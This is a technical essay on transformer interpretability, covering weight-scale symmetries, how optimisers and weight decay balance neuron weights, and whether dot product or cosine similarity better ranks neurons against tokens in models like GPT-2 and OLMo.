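D(t) = e^(−2λt) D(0) + η ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2λ(t−τ)) (|g_in|² − |g_out|²) dτ

The first term is the contribution from initialisation, which shrinks during training. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which Kunin and colleagues used in one of their runs, it halves after about 35,000 steps.

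The second term comes from the finite size of the steps. Lengthening w_in and shortening w_out makes g_in smaller and g_out larger, so this term pushes the weight vectors' lengths back towards each other when they are very unequal. It pushes them towards the point where the two gradients have equal lengths, though the weight vectors may still differ in length there.

Random batches of training data add noise to the gradient, but the same cancellation holds for every batch's gradient, so the noise changes D only when the steps are finite. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) show that, under certain assumptions, the resulting error for stochastic gradient descent is bounded by a term proportional to the square of the step size.

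Kunin and colleagues tested their formula on VGG-16, an image classifier, during 100 passes through its training data. The measured differences between the squared lengths of adjacent layers' weights matched the predictions almost perfectly, and these differences shrank to zero when the decay was strong enough. For this kind of training, the weight-decay argument holds if training lasts long enough.

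Decay alone doesn't equalise the lengths, because balance also depends on what the gradient steps conserve. Suppose the lengths are 10 and 3, and decay shrinks both by 1%, to 9.9 and 2.97. Their ratio is still 3.33. If gradient flow then restores the product to 30 while keeping D at its reduced value, the lengths become 9.92 and 3.03, and the ratio falls to 3.28.

### Adam

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. AdamW adds decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly and isn't included in the gradient estimates.

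Marcotte and colleagues looked for conserved quantities under a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. In two-layer linear networks, they found none, except when each layer has a single weight. Without a conserved quantity, there is no guarantee that training with weight decay will balance the sizes of the two layers' weights.

Under AdamW, the length of a vector can come largely from the settings of the optimiser. Suppose that each update is, on average, perpendicular to the weights and changes every entry by about the learning rate. For a vector with n entries, growth from the updates then cancels shrinkage from the decay when

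|w|² ≈ ηn/(2λ)

With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and n = 768, the length settles at about 1.07. Halving the learning rate would reduce it to about 0.76. A neuron's two vectors would end up equally long, since both have n entries, and their length would not depend on what the neuron does. Real updates aren't always perpendicular to the weights, so the vectors' lengths can differ from this value for reasons related to the neuron's function.

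Experiments on whole models also show that weight size is closely tied to the learning rate. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) forced the lengths of language models' weight matrices to follow very different trajectories during training, while adjusting the learning rate so that its ratio to each matrix's length stayed the same. The loss curves nearly coincided in all 26 comparisons, with average differences below 0.005. In a 124-million-parameter model, the differences were 0.0018 to 0.0026, whereas changing the random seed produced differences of 0.011 to 0.016.

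The size of a weight matrix is therefore weak evidence of how well a model predicts text. But two models with the same loss can compute different functions, so the experiment doesn't show that size is irrelevant to individual neurons.

### No standard optimiser treats equivalent weights alike

In *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (October 2026), Kim proves a more general result. Suppose two sets of weights define the same model, and both are trained with the same optimiser, learning rate and data. No standard optimiser, including gradient descent, Adam, AdamW and Lion, guarantees that they will still define the same model after every step.

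The proof uses the fact that multiplying a matrix by c divides its gradient by c. To keep the models equivalent, the matrix's update would have to become c times larger, but gradient descent makes it c times smaller. Adam leaves the update about the same size, which is still too small.

Kim illustrates this with a model that has two weights, a and b, and the loss (ab)²/2. The starting points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a product of 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam's first step subtracts 0.01 from each weight, so the product falls to 0.980 in the first case and 0.899 in the second. AdamW would change the product by the same amount in both cases only if each weight had its own learning rate, weight decay and stabilising constant, adjusted to its scale.

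To measure the effect in language models, Kim multiplied one matrix of each pair by e^(0.2ℓ) or a similar factor, where ℓ is the layer's number, and divided the other by the same factor. This edit did not change the initial model's function. The table gives the largest ratio between the sizes of a layer's w_up and w_out matrices in SwiGLU models, after the edit and at the end of training. The ratios after the edit assume the matrices were equally large before it.

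| Model | Ratio after edit | Final ratio | Perplexity | Perplexity without edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 81 | 2.1 | 32.5 | 31.8 |
| 12 layers, stronger edit | 735 | 5.4 | 33.4 | 31.8 |
| 48 layers | 150 million | 6,000 | 63.2 | 28.5 |
| 22 layers, 1.2 billion parameters | 4,400 | 63 | 221.2 | 23.8 |

Each row comes from a single run, and in the largest model Kim also rescaled the attention layers. In every case, training removed much but not all of the imbalance, so the starting scale still affected the final weights. The starting scale also changed which function the model learned.

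Rebalancing the matrices every 100 steps brought the largest model's perplexity back to 23.7. In a 101-million-parameter ReLU model, a milder edit to the attention layers raised perplexity from 22.88 to 23.28, averaged over seven seeds, and rebalancing brought it down to 22.90. Without an edit, rebalancing left perplexity almost unchanged.

These edits create far larger imbalances than ordinary training does in MLP layers. In the unedited SwiGLU models, the two matrices stayed within about 7% of each other in size. In unedited ReLU models, the largest ratio grew by about 4% with 24 layers and 10% with 48.

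Attention matrices can drift further apart in size. In Pythia 410M, the query and key matrices began nearly equal in size but ended up differing by a factor of up to about 6, while in Pythia 1B they stayed within about 4% of each other.

Scale also affects fine-tuning. Kim divided the query matrices of GPT-2 Large by 8, multiplied the key matrices by 8, and trained the model for 200 steps. Its top prediction then differed at 7.3% of positions from that of a copy whose matrices Kim had balanced before training. When Kim balanced both versions and started them with fresh optimiser states, their predictions stayed identical.

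### The LayerNorm gain

The commenter also pointed out that LayerNorm's gain can change the scale, and thought that weight decay doesn't cover it. Some training set-ups do leave it out: when Kim fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium with Lion, the decay applied to matrices but not to vectors such as the gain. Folding shows how the gain affects a neuron. If n is the normalised stream before the gain g and bias β, then

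w_in·(g ⊙ n + β) + b = (g ⊙ w_in)·n + (b + w_in·β)

The folded input weights are g ⊙ w_in, and the folded bias is b + w_in·β. We can also move scale from the weights into g and β, by multiplying an entry of g and the matching entry of β by c and dividing every neuron's weight for that entry by c. All pre-activations stay the same, so this works for GELU as well as ReLU.

If the penalty covers w_in but not the gain, shrinking all of the layer's input weights and enlarging the gain to compensate always lowers the penalty. The penalised loss then has no minimum, and the objection is correct that the balance theorem no longer fixes the layer's scale.

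All neurons in a layer share the same gain, so the gain can't double one neuron's pre-activation and leave another's unchanged. It would have to be both 2 and 1 on every entry that both neurons use. For any given gain, a ReLU neuron's penalty is still lowest when its unfolded w_in and w_out have the same length. Neurons within a layer can therefore stay balanced with each other, even though comparisons between layers fail.

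Suppose every entry of the gain is 1 in one layer and 4 in another, and each layer contains a balanced ReLU neuron whose input and output weight vectors have lengths that multiply to 36 after the gain is folded into the input weights.

| | Gain 1 | Gain 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of unfolded w_in | 6 | 3 |
| Length of folded w_in | 6 | 12 |
| Length of w_out | 6 | 3 |
| Folded product | 36 | 36 |

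If the two output vectors point in the same direction, the second neuron's congruence with every token is half the first's, even though their folded products are equal. Within either layer, ranking balanced neurons by the length of w_out would still give the same order as ranking them by the folded product.

Real gains differ from entry to entry, so even within a layer the agreement is only approximate. For example, the input weights (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have length 3, but folding in a gain of (2, 0.5) changes their lengths to 6 and 1.5. Such a gain also changes the angles between input weights and token vectors.

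Liu and colleagues found that trainable gains affect the link between weight size and learning rate. In a version of their model without normalised queries and keys, fixing the gains raised the average difference between loss curves from 0.005 to 0.018. The gains may compensate for the imposed weight sizes, but Liu and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

### What a length is evidence of

Kim also compared matrix sizes in released models, including the up and output matrices of Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1. The comparison leaves out GPT-2's MLP layers, because GELU has no exact scale symmetry. None of these measurements shows whether individual neurons in GPT-2, OPT or Llama are balanced. A layer could have equally large matrices even if half its neurons had input weights twice as long as their output weights and the other half had the reverse.

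The function a ReLU neuron computes determines the product of two lengths, the length of w_in with the gain folded in and the length of w_out. How that product is divided between the two vectors depends on initialisation, the optimiser, weight decay and the gain. The same is true of w_up and w_out in a gated neuron. In a GELU neuron, the function also determines the length of w_in with the gain folded in.

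A long w_out is therefore better evidence when the neurons being compared are in the same layer. Miller and Neo's search compared neurons from all 36 layers of GPT-2 Large, so differences in scale between layers may have affected its ranking. GELU limits how freely a neuron's two vectors can be rescaled against each other, but it doesn't give the layers a common scale.

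## Should a neuron be compared with tokens by dot product or by cosine similarity?

The dot product of a neuron's output weights with a token's vector gives the change in that token's logit per unit of activation. Cosine similarity measures only how closely the two directions match. The dot product is therefore the right measure for ranking tokens by one neuron's effect on them. Neither measure is enough to rank neurons by their effect on one token, because the dot product depends on the scale of each neuron's output weights, which may be arbitrary, and cosine similarity leaves out how strongly the neurons fire.

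### What enters the logit

Suppose the model ends with a LayerNorm that has gain g and bias β. Let r be the final residual stream, μ the mean of its entries and σ their standard deviation. The logit of token t is then

u_t·(g ⊙ (r − μ)/σ + β)

A neuron with activation a has added a w_out to r. Its direct contribution to the logit is

a (w_out·û_t)/σ, with û_t = g ⊙ u_t

Here w_out is the output weights minus the mean of their entries, which LayerNorm would remove anyway. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so with RMSNorm the output weights are left uncentered, and the root mean square of r replaces σ. û_t is the token's unembedding vector u_t multiplied elementwise by the gain. In GPT-2, u_t is also the token's embedding, but û_t generally isn't.

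At a given position, σ changes the size of each neuron's effect on the logits, but not the ranking of neurons or tokens. If the activation is 10 and the dot product is 3, the neuron adds 6 to the logit when σ is 5, and 3 when σ is 10.

This formula is the best argument for the dot product, because cosine similarity divides by the lengths of w_out and û_t, which the model never does.

The best argument for cosine similarity is that a ReLU neuron can be rescaled without changing the function it computes. Rescaling multiplies the activation a by some factor and divides w_out·û_t by the same factor, so their product in the formula stays the same. The dot product therefore depends on the neuron's arbitrary scale, while the cosine does not.

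### One neuron, many tokens

Rescaling a neuron by a positive factor doesn't change the order of its dot products with tokens, and neither does dividing those dot products by the length of w_out. Cosine similarity therefore ranks tokens differently from the dot product only because it also divides by the length of each token's vector.

Suppose w_out has length 2 and the neuron has an activation of 5, with σ equal to 1:

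| Token | Length of û_t | Cosine | Dot product | Added to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Q | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 8 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1.2 |

Cosine similarity ranks R first, although the neuron hardly changes R's logit. Sorting by dot product shows which logits the neuron raises most. Cosine similarity can still be useful for judging whether a token is related to this neuron in particular, because a token with a long vector gets large dot products from many neurons and may rank near the top for all of them.

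The sign of a gated neuron's w_out is arbitrary, so w_out alone doesn't determine which end of the token list the neuron promotes, whether tokens are ranked by dot product or by cosine similarity.

### One token, many neurons

When the token is fixed, the length of its vector doesn't matter, and the two measures differ only in whether they divide by the length of w_out. That length is arbitrary for ReLU neurons, so neuron A in the earlier example could have a congruence of 0.3, 3 or 30 and make the same contribution.

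Cosine similarity gives the same answer for all three versions of A, but it can't rank neurons by contribution. For example, the w_out vectors of two ReLU neurons might have cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with a token's vector of length 1, while the product of the lengths of w_in and w_out is 1 for the first neuron and 50 for the second. If each neuron's pre-activation equals the length of its w_in, the first adds 0.6 to the token's logit and the second adds 15.

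### The congruence search, step by step

Miller and Neo search for cleanly associated neurons by finding each neuron's most congruent token and each token's most congruent neuron, then keeping only the pairs that appear in both lists. Rescaling a neuron doesn't affect the first step, which compares tokens for one neuron, but it can change the result of the second, which compares neurons. Keeping only the shared pairs doesn't fix this, because a rescaled neuron can drop out of the second list or displace others from it.

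The final score is even more sensitive to scale, because it multiplies two leads that both depend on scale. In the earlier three-neuron example, neuron A had a congruence of 5 with " an", 4 ahead of its next token and 3 ahead of the next neuron, for a score of 12. If neuron A's w_out were half as long, the leads would be 2 and 0.5 and the score would be 1, below neuron B's 2. If it were twice as long, both leads would be 8 and the score would be 64.

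Using cosine similarity throughout would make the neuron comparisons invariant, but would also change which token each neuron prefers. A better fix is to divide by the length of w_out and leave the token vectors alone. Suppose the output weights of A, B and C have lengths 10, 20 and 5:

| Dot product with w_out at length 1 | " an" | " though" | " however" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
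| Neuron B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| Neuron C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each neuron keeps its preferred token, and A with " an" still ranks first, with a score of 0.12. But C is now the best match for both " though" and " however", so it replaces B. Rescaling the neurons cannot change this result. Whether C does more than B to predict " however" still depends on how active the two neurons are.

### Repairing the score

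Neo's suggested score, congruence times the average squared input weight, still grows in proportion to α under a rescaling. Taking the square root of the average would remove the problem. Apart from a constant, the score is then

|w_in| (w_out·û_t)

This score is invariant for ReLU neurons. With RMSNorm and the gain folded into w_in, the input x has length √d, where d is the width of the stream. If x were equally likely to point in any direction, w_in·x would have a standard deviation of |w_in|. The score is then roughly the change in the logit, before division by σ, when the activation changes by one such standard deviation. The score also corrects for differences in gain between layers. The two neurons from layers with gains of 1 and 4 in the previous section get equal scores, although one has half the congruence of the other.

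However, the score leaves out the bias. Take two ReLU neurons whose input weights have length 1, with biases of −1 and −3. If their dot products with x follow a standard normal distribution, the first is active on 16% of inputs and the second on 0.13%. The first neuron's average activation is about 220 times the second's, yet they get the same score if their congruences are equal. Real inputs also aren't spread evenly over all directions, so two neurons with the same bias and the same length of w_in can still differ in how often they fire.

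Multiplying the congruence by a measured activation takes both the bias and the inputs into account. The result is invariant for ReLU neurons and for gated ones, where a sign flip reverses both factors. But someone has to run the model on a set of texts and decide which activation is typical. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere, while another always has an activation of 1:

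| Summary of the activation | Rarely active neuron | Constant neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 1 |
| Root mean square | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.995 | 0 |
| Maximum | 10 | 1 |

With equal congruences, the mean ranks the constant neuron higher, while the maximum ranks the other neuron higher. The constant neuron acts like a bias, raising the token's logit everywhere, so it doesn't help the model decide when to predict the token. The standard deviation is better for finding neurons that do. Its square times the squared congruence is the variance of the neuron's contribution to the logit, apart from σ. This is the single-token counterpart of Asiaee's pruning score.

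### Folding and centring

Cosine similarity depends on preparatory steps that people often leave unstated, such as folding the final normalization scales g into the unembedding vector u_t to get û_t. Let w_out = (1, 1), u_t = (1, −1) and g = (2, 0.5). The cosine between w_out and u_t is 0, which suggests that the neuron has no effect on the token. After folding, û_t = (2, −0.5), so the dot product that enters the logit is 1.5 and the cosine is 0.51. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) also multiplies the final scales into the unembedding matrix when it rewrites a LayerNorm model in RMSNorm form.

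Another step is to subtract the average token vector from every token's vector. This doesn't change the model's probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but it can change cosines greatly. In a vocabulary of two tokens with vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), a neuron with w_out = (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.995 with both, but it raises both logits equally and so has no effect on the probabilities. A neuron with w_out = (0, 1) has cosines of only 0.1 and −0.1, yet it does change the probabilities, because it raises one logit and lowers the other. After centring, the token vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first neuron has a dot product of 0 with both and the second has cosines of 1 and −1.

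Centring subtracts a neuron's average dot product over the vocabulary from each of its dot products. This keeps their order the same but can change which neuron ranks highest for a token. If one neuron's dot product with a token is 5 and its average is 4.5, while another's is 2 and its average is 0, the centred values are 0.5 and 2. The second neuron therefore does more to distinguish the token from the rest of the vocabulary. Strictly, the average should weight each token by its current probability, which depends on the text.

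A few very large entries can also dominate a cosine. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) cites Ethayarajh's finding that dominant directions strongly influence cosines between a model's internal vectors. Suppose two vectors of width 1,280 each have an entry of 30 in the same position, and their other entries are 1 or −1 at random. Their expected cosine is about 0.41, nearly all of it due to that entry. If one of them is a token vector and the gain is 0.1 for that entry and 1 for all others, folding reduces the cosine to about 0.05. An entry that stays large after folding affects the logit, but if it is the same for every token, it shifts all logits equally and centring removes it.

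### How high is a high cosine?

The cosine similarity of two independent random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In GPT-2 Large, where d is 1,280, the standard deviation is 0.028. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore 3.6 standard deviations from zero, even though the directions are 84 degrees apart.

A researcher who picks the best match from a long list should expect much higher values by chance:

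| Width of the stream | Standard deviation | Typical highest cosine among 50,000 random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| 1,280 | 0.028 | 0.12 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.07 |

If the neurons were random vectors, the highest cosine similarity between one token and the 184,320 neurons of GPT-2 Large would typically be 0.13. The highest over all 9 billion pairs of neurons and tokens would be about 0.18. A neuron whose best token has a cosine of 0.12 is thus no more closely matched than a random vector would be.

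These figures assume that the vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Trained vectors often share directions, which makes high cosines more common. A random baseline with matching statistics, like the one Geva and colleagues used for their annotations, is therefore safer than the formula.

### Are cosines between learned vectors arbitrary?

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more basic objection. It studies a simple recommender system in which every user and every item has a vector, and their dot product predicts whether the user will choose the item. One can pick a different factor for each entry, multiply that entry by it in every user vector, and divide that entry by it in every item vector. The predictions stay the same, but the cosines change.

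This freedom depends on the training penalty. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two matrices, any factors are allowed. When the vectors have as many entries as there are items, one choice makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as weight decay does, the solution is unique up to rotations, and the cosines are well defined. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity. Their proofs cover linear models, but they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks.

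*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but blames the training method. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, the freedom disappears, because the factors would change the lengths. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, since the factors have already changed their directions. By this standard, there is little support for using cosines with token vectors in language models, because the length of a token's vector still affects its logit even though the models normalise the stream.

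The final normalisation prevents the same exchange between a neuron's output weights and a token's vector. Suppose we double the second entry of everything written to a two-entry stream. Before the doubling, RMSNorm turns the stream (1, 7) into (0.2, 1.4). Afterwards the stream is (1, 14), which RMSNorm turns into (0.1, 1.41), so the first normalised entry halves even though we rescaled only the second. The stream (7, 1) becomes (7, 2), and its first normalised entry falls by only 3%. No fixed change to the later weights can correct both the halving and the 3% fall.

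*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) therefore restricts its argument to orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections) once a model has normalisation layers. Ashkboos and colleagues prove that any orthogonal matrix works for models with RMSNorm. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LayerNorm allows fewer, because subtracting the mean removes the component along the direction in which all entries are equal. Orthogonal matrices preserve dot products, lengths and cosines, so none of these changes affects a neuron reading. One can also multiply everything written to the stream by the same positive number, which multiplies all congruences by that number but leaves their order and all cosines the same.

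Cain's experiments show how much cosines can change without such a restriction. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, he applied an invertible matrix to the last hidden layer and its inverse to the classifier's weights. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. Each vector kept roughly eight of its ten nearest neighbours. In a small image classifier, the average change in cosine was 0.05. Both networks fed the hidden layer straight into a linear classifier without normalisation, so the results don't carry over to the residual stream.

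One exact version of the freedom survives in language models whose unembedding matrix is separate from the embedding matrix. One can multiply an entry of the final gain and bias by any nonzero factor and divide the same entry of every u_t by it. This leaves the logits and the cosines with û_t unchanged but can greatly change the cosines with u_t, so folding the gain is necessary to get a well-defined answer.

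### Is the ordinary inner product the right one?

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines lengths and angles. The dot product is the ordinary one. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that training gives no reason to prefer it. Training depends on the final context vector λ and the token vectors γ only through softmax probabilities. For any invertible matrix A and constant vector c, replacing

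γ with Aγ + c, and λ with A^(−T)λ

leaves those probabilities unchanged (A^(−T) is the transpose of A's inverse). But it changes the angles between token vectors.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product by a rule about meaning: concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. One example is whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under further assumptions, this leads to

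⟨γ₁, γ₂⟩ = γ₁·Σ⁻¹γ₂

where γ₁ and γ₂ are differences between token vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of all token vectors. The rule doesn't determine a unique inner product, and this is the simplest one that fits.

They tested it on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using word pairs such as "king" and "queen". Under their inner product, most unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular. To their surprise, the same was largely true under the ordinary inner product, although the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product did not reflect meaning, while theirs still did. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) similarly reports that features learned from an unembedding matrix had no coherent meaning unless the researchers first transformed the matrix to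 even out its covariance.

Finding that concepts are nearly perpendicular is weak evidence on its own, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the reported orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. But chance doesn't explain two other results from Park and colleagues. Related concepts, such as different verb forms, had clearly non-zero inner products. Adding the vector for the change from male to female, computed with their inner product, also raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing that of "King" relative to "king".

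The change-of-basis argument bears less on the dot product w_out·û_t than on the cosine. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish vectors that a model adds to its internal state, such as a neuron's output weights w_out, from vectors the model uses to read that state, such as the token vectors û_t. A change of basis transforms the two kinds in opposite ways, so the dot product of w_out and û_t stays the same under any invertible matrix. Their cosine also depends on each vector's length, which only rotations and reflections preserve.

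The normalisation layers rule out most changes of basis in the residual stream, so the ordinary cosine is well defined there, but that doesn't make it a measure of shared meaning. Park and colleagues say their work doesn't address model weights or intermediate layers, so their experiments can't settle whether cosine measures shared meaning for neurons.

One alternative avoids the choice of inner product. For each neuron, compute the mean m and standard deviation D of its dot products over the whole vocabulary, and give each token the standard score

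(w_out·û_t − m)/D

The score preserves the neuron's ranking of tokens, and it doesn't change if someone rescales the neuron by a positive factor, centres the token vectors or applies any invertible change of basis. D is the length of w_out under Park and colleagues' inner product. Avrahamy and colleagues use the same standardisation to find the tokens that stand out in a projection. The score measures how unusual a token is for a neuron but, like cosine similarity, leaves out how strongly the neuron fires.

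### Tokens that appear at the top of many lists

When Miller and Neo listed the most congruent neuron for each token, some strange tokens had very high values. Many of these seemed to belong to one neuron in the last layer, but they also ranked near the top for many other neurons. Miller and Neo suspected hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be among the nearest neighbours of many others.

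Hubs aren't always errors. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) finds strong hubness when language models compare a context with the token vectors, but the hubs there are common words that are often reasonable guesses. This doesn't explain why strange tokens appear at the top of many neurons' lists.

A likely explanation is that the model hardly saw these tokens in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for such under-trained tokens in many models. They tested candidates with repetitive prompts that make a model very likely to output a normal token, and confirmed a candidate if its probability stayed below 1%. They confirmed 49 of 999 candidates in GPT-2 Medium and 67 of 999 in GPT-2 XL, the sizes on either side of GPT-2 Large. Many came from usernames, such as " RandomRedditor".

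Training pushes the vectors of all tokens that are never the right answer in nearly the same direction, away from the model's average output. Land and Bartolo therefore expect these under-trained tokens to share a direction, which allows the model to give them all very low logits. Suppose ordinary tokens have a component of 2 along some direction and under-trained tokens have −1. If a neuron's output weights have a component of −3 along it, this direction contributes −6 to the neuron's dot product with ordinary tokens and 3 to its dot product with under-trained tokens. Under-trained tokens could then fill the top of the token list for this neuron, and for any other neuron with a large negative component along that direction. The model would still almost never output them, because their logits start so low.

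Length can make this worse. Avrahamy and colleagues exclude such tokens from their method because vectors of extreme length act as "degenerate attractors". Cosine similarity removes the effect of length but not that of the shared direction, and it can rank very short vectors too highly. In models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the input embeddings of unseen tokens shrink towards zero or stay at their small initial values. Such an embedding has almost no effect on a neuron that reads it, but its cosine with the neuron's input weights can be as high as any other token's. Excluding under-trained tokens before ranking works for both measures.

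### Which measure for which claim

All the measures below use token vectors with the final gain folded in, and all cover only a neuron's direct effect on the logits.

| Claim | Suitable measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| This neuron raises these tokens' logits most | Dot products, sorted over the vocabulary | Under-trained tokens may fill the list, and for gated neurons the sign is undefined |
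| This token stands out for this neuron | Standard score over the vocabulary | The best of 50,000 tokens scores about 4 by chance, and the neuron may rarely fire |
| This neuron's output points towards this token more than other neurons' outputs do | Cosine similarity, with centred token vectors | Large shared entries can dominate it, and the neuron may have little effect |
| This neuron could affect this token more than other neurons could | Dot product times the length of w_in, with the gain folded into w_in | Bias and actual inputs are missing, and the invariance is exact only for ReLU |
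| This neuron contributes more to this token's logit than other neurons do | Activation times dot product, divided by σ, measured on texts | The result depends on the texts and on how one averages |
| This neuron and this token belong together exclusively | Congruence search with every w_out scaled to length 1 | Several neurons may share the work, and a less well-aligned neuron may be more active |

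## What does the angle between a neuron's input and output weights show?

The angle between w_in and w_out shows whether an active neuron adds to the direction it detects, subtracts from it, or writes in a different direction. In gated models, the sign of the effect also depends on the gate, which on most tokens reverses the sign expected from the weights.

### Adding, removing or writing something else

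A ReLU neuron with w_in = (1, 0) and no bias has an activation of 2 when the normalised stream is (2, 1). If w_out = (0.5, 0), its cosine similarity with w_in is 1, and the neuron adds (1, 0), which is more of the direction it detected. If w_out = (−0.5, 0), the cosine is −1, and the neuron subtracts the same amount. If w_out = (0, 0.5), the cosine is 0, and the neuron adds (0, 1), which doesn't change the component along the detected direction. Most real neurons fall in between. For example, w_out = (0.3, 0.4) has a cosine of 0.6 with w_in, and the neuron adds 0.6 along the detected direction and 0.8 perpendicular to it.

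Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, compared the output weights of every neuron in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J with the input weights of every neuron in the same model. The closest matches were usually within the same layer, although Kearney had expected a layer's output weights to match the input weights of the next few layers, which would let neurons pass information forward. Many neurons' output weights matched their own input weights, with either the same sign (which Kearney called "preserve" neurons) or the opposite sign ("erase" neurons). Kearney suggested that the residual stream has too little room for everything the model computes, so some neurons clear out old information while others protect what is still needed.

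To test this, Kearney ran text through GPT-2 and looked at a few neurons from layer 1, which seemed to have the most neurons of both kinds. Along an erase neuron's input direction, the output of the whole MLP layer was only somewhat correlated with the layer's input, and removing that neuron raised the correlation substantially. Removing a preserve neuron made the correlation vanish or turn negative. A single neuron can noticeably change its layer's output along one direction, at least among neurons picked for their extreme weights.

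### Scale cancels

A neuron's congruence with a token depends on how the neuron is scaled, but the dot product of its own two vectors doesn't:

(α w_in)·(w_out/α) = w_in·w_out

In a gated neuron, multiplying w_up by a positive or negative factor and dividing w_out by the same factor also leaves w_up·w_out unchanged. Neither the dot product nor the cosine here depends on the arbitrary choice of scale, so both describe the neuron itself.

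Cosine similarity shows how much of what a neuron writes lies along the direction it reads, while the dot product shows how strongly the neuron responds along that direction. If the normalised stream grows by a small amount ε along an active ReLU neuron's input direction, the neuron writes ε(w_in·w_out) more along that direction. Suppose two such neurons both have a cosine of 0.5, but the lengths of w_in and w_out multiply to 1 in the first and 50 in the second. Their dot products are 0.5 and 25, so the first neuron adds 0.5ε and the second adds 25ε.

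Multiplying w_up by c and dividing w_out by c leaves w_gate and the model's outputs unchanged, but divides w_gate·w_out by c. So unlike w_up·w_out, which stays the same, w_gate·w_out can take any non-zero size and either sign in the same model, unless it is zero to begin with.

### The pattern in GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* plotted the cosine between w_in and w_out against how often each neuron had a positive activation, in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M. Almost all the neurons that were active very often had input and output weights in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the layers, and few were "universal", meaning that GPT-2 models trained from other random seeds usually had no neuron active on the same texts. The paper lists the pattern as unexplained.

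The algebra explains what such a neuron does, but not why training produces it. A ReLU neuron that is active on every token is a linear function. Ignoring normalisation, let w_in = (1, 0), b = 4 and w_out = (−0.5, 0). If the first entry of the stream varies between −1 and 1, the activation varies between 3 and 5, and the first entry ends up between −2.5 and −1.5, which is half its original range. The layer's output bias can cancel the constant shift of −2, so the neuron's net effect is to shrink values along one direction on every token. This fits Kearney's observation that adding an erase neuron's output narrowed the spread of values along its input direction.

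The cosines also stayed roughly between −0.8 and 0.8. At a cosine of 0.8, the angle is 37 degrees, and 36% of the squared length of w_out is perpendicular to w_in. So even the neurons with the most closely matched weights write partly in a direction perpendicular to the one they read.

### Six classes of gated neurons

Gerstner and Schütze extended the method to gated neurons in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The largest has 9 billion parameters, and computing all the cosines took less than a minute per model. They classified neurons by the cosine of w_up with w_out and the cosine of w_gate with w_out, ignoring the sign of the second because it is arbitrary. They treated a cosine as different from zero if its absolute value was above 0.5. The last column of the table gives each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B.

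| Class | w_up and w_out | w_gate and w_out | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | similar | aligned | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | similar | unrelated | 34.7% |
| Depletion | opposite | aligned | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | unrelated | aligned | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | 54.6% |

Gerstner and Schütze illustrate the classes with a direction that represents "review" as the next token. Suppose w_up and w_out both point along it, while w_gate detects that a verb should come next. This is a conditional enrichment neuron. When the residual stream indicates a verb, the neuron strengthens the stream's existing component along the "review" direction, adding "review" if that component is positive and subtracting it if negative. With w_out reversed, it would be a conditional depletion neuron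 and would weaken the component instead. In a proportional change neuron, w_gate and w_out lie along "review" and w_up detects the verb. The presence of "review" then opens the gate, and how strongly the stream indicates a verb determines how much "review" the neuron adds or subtracts.

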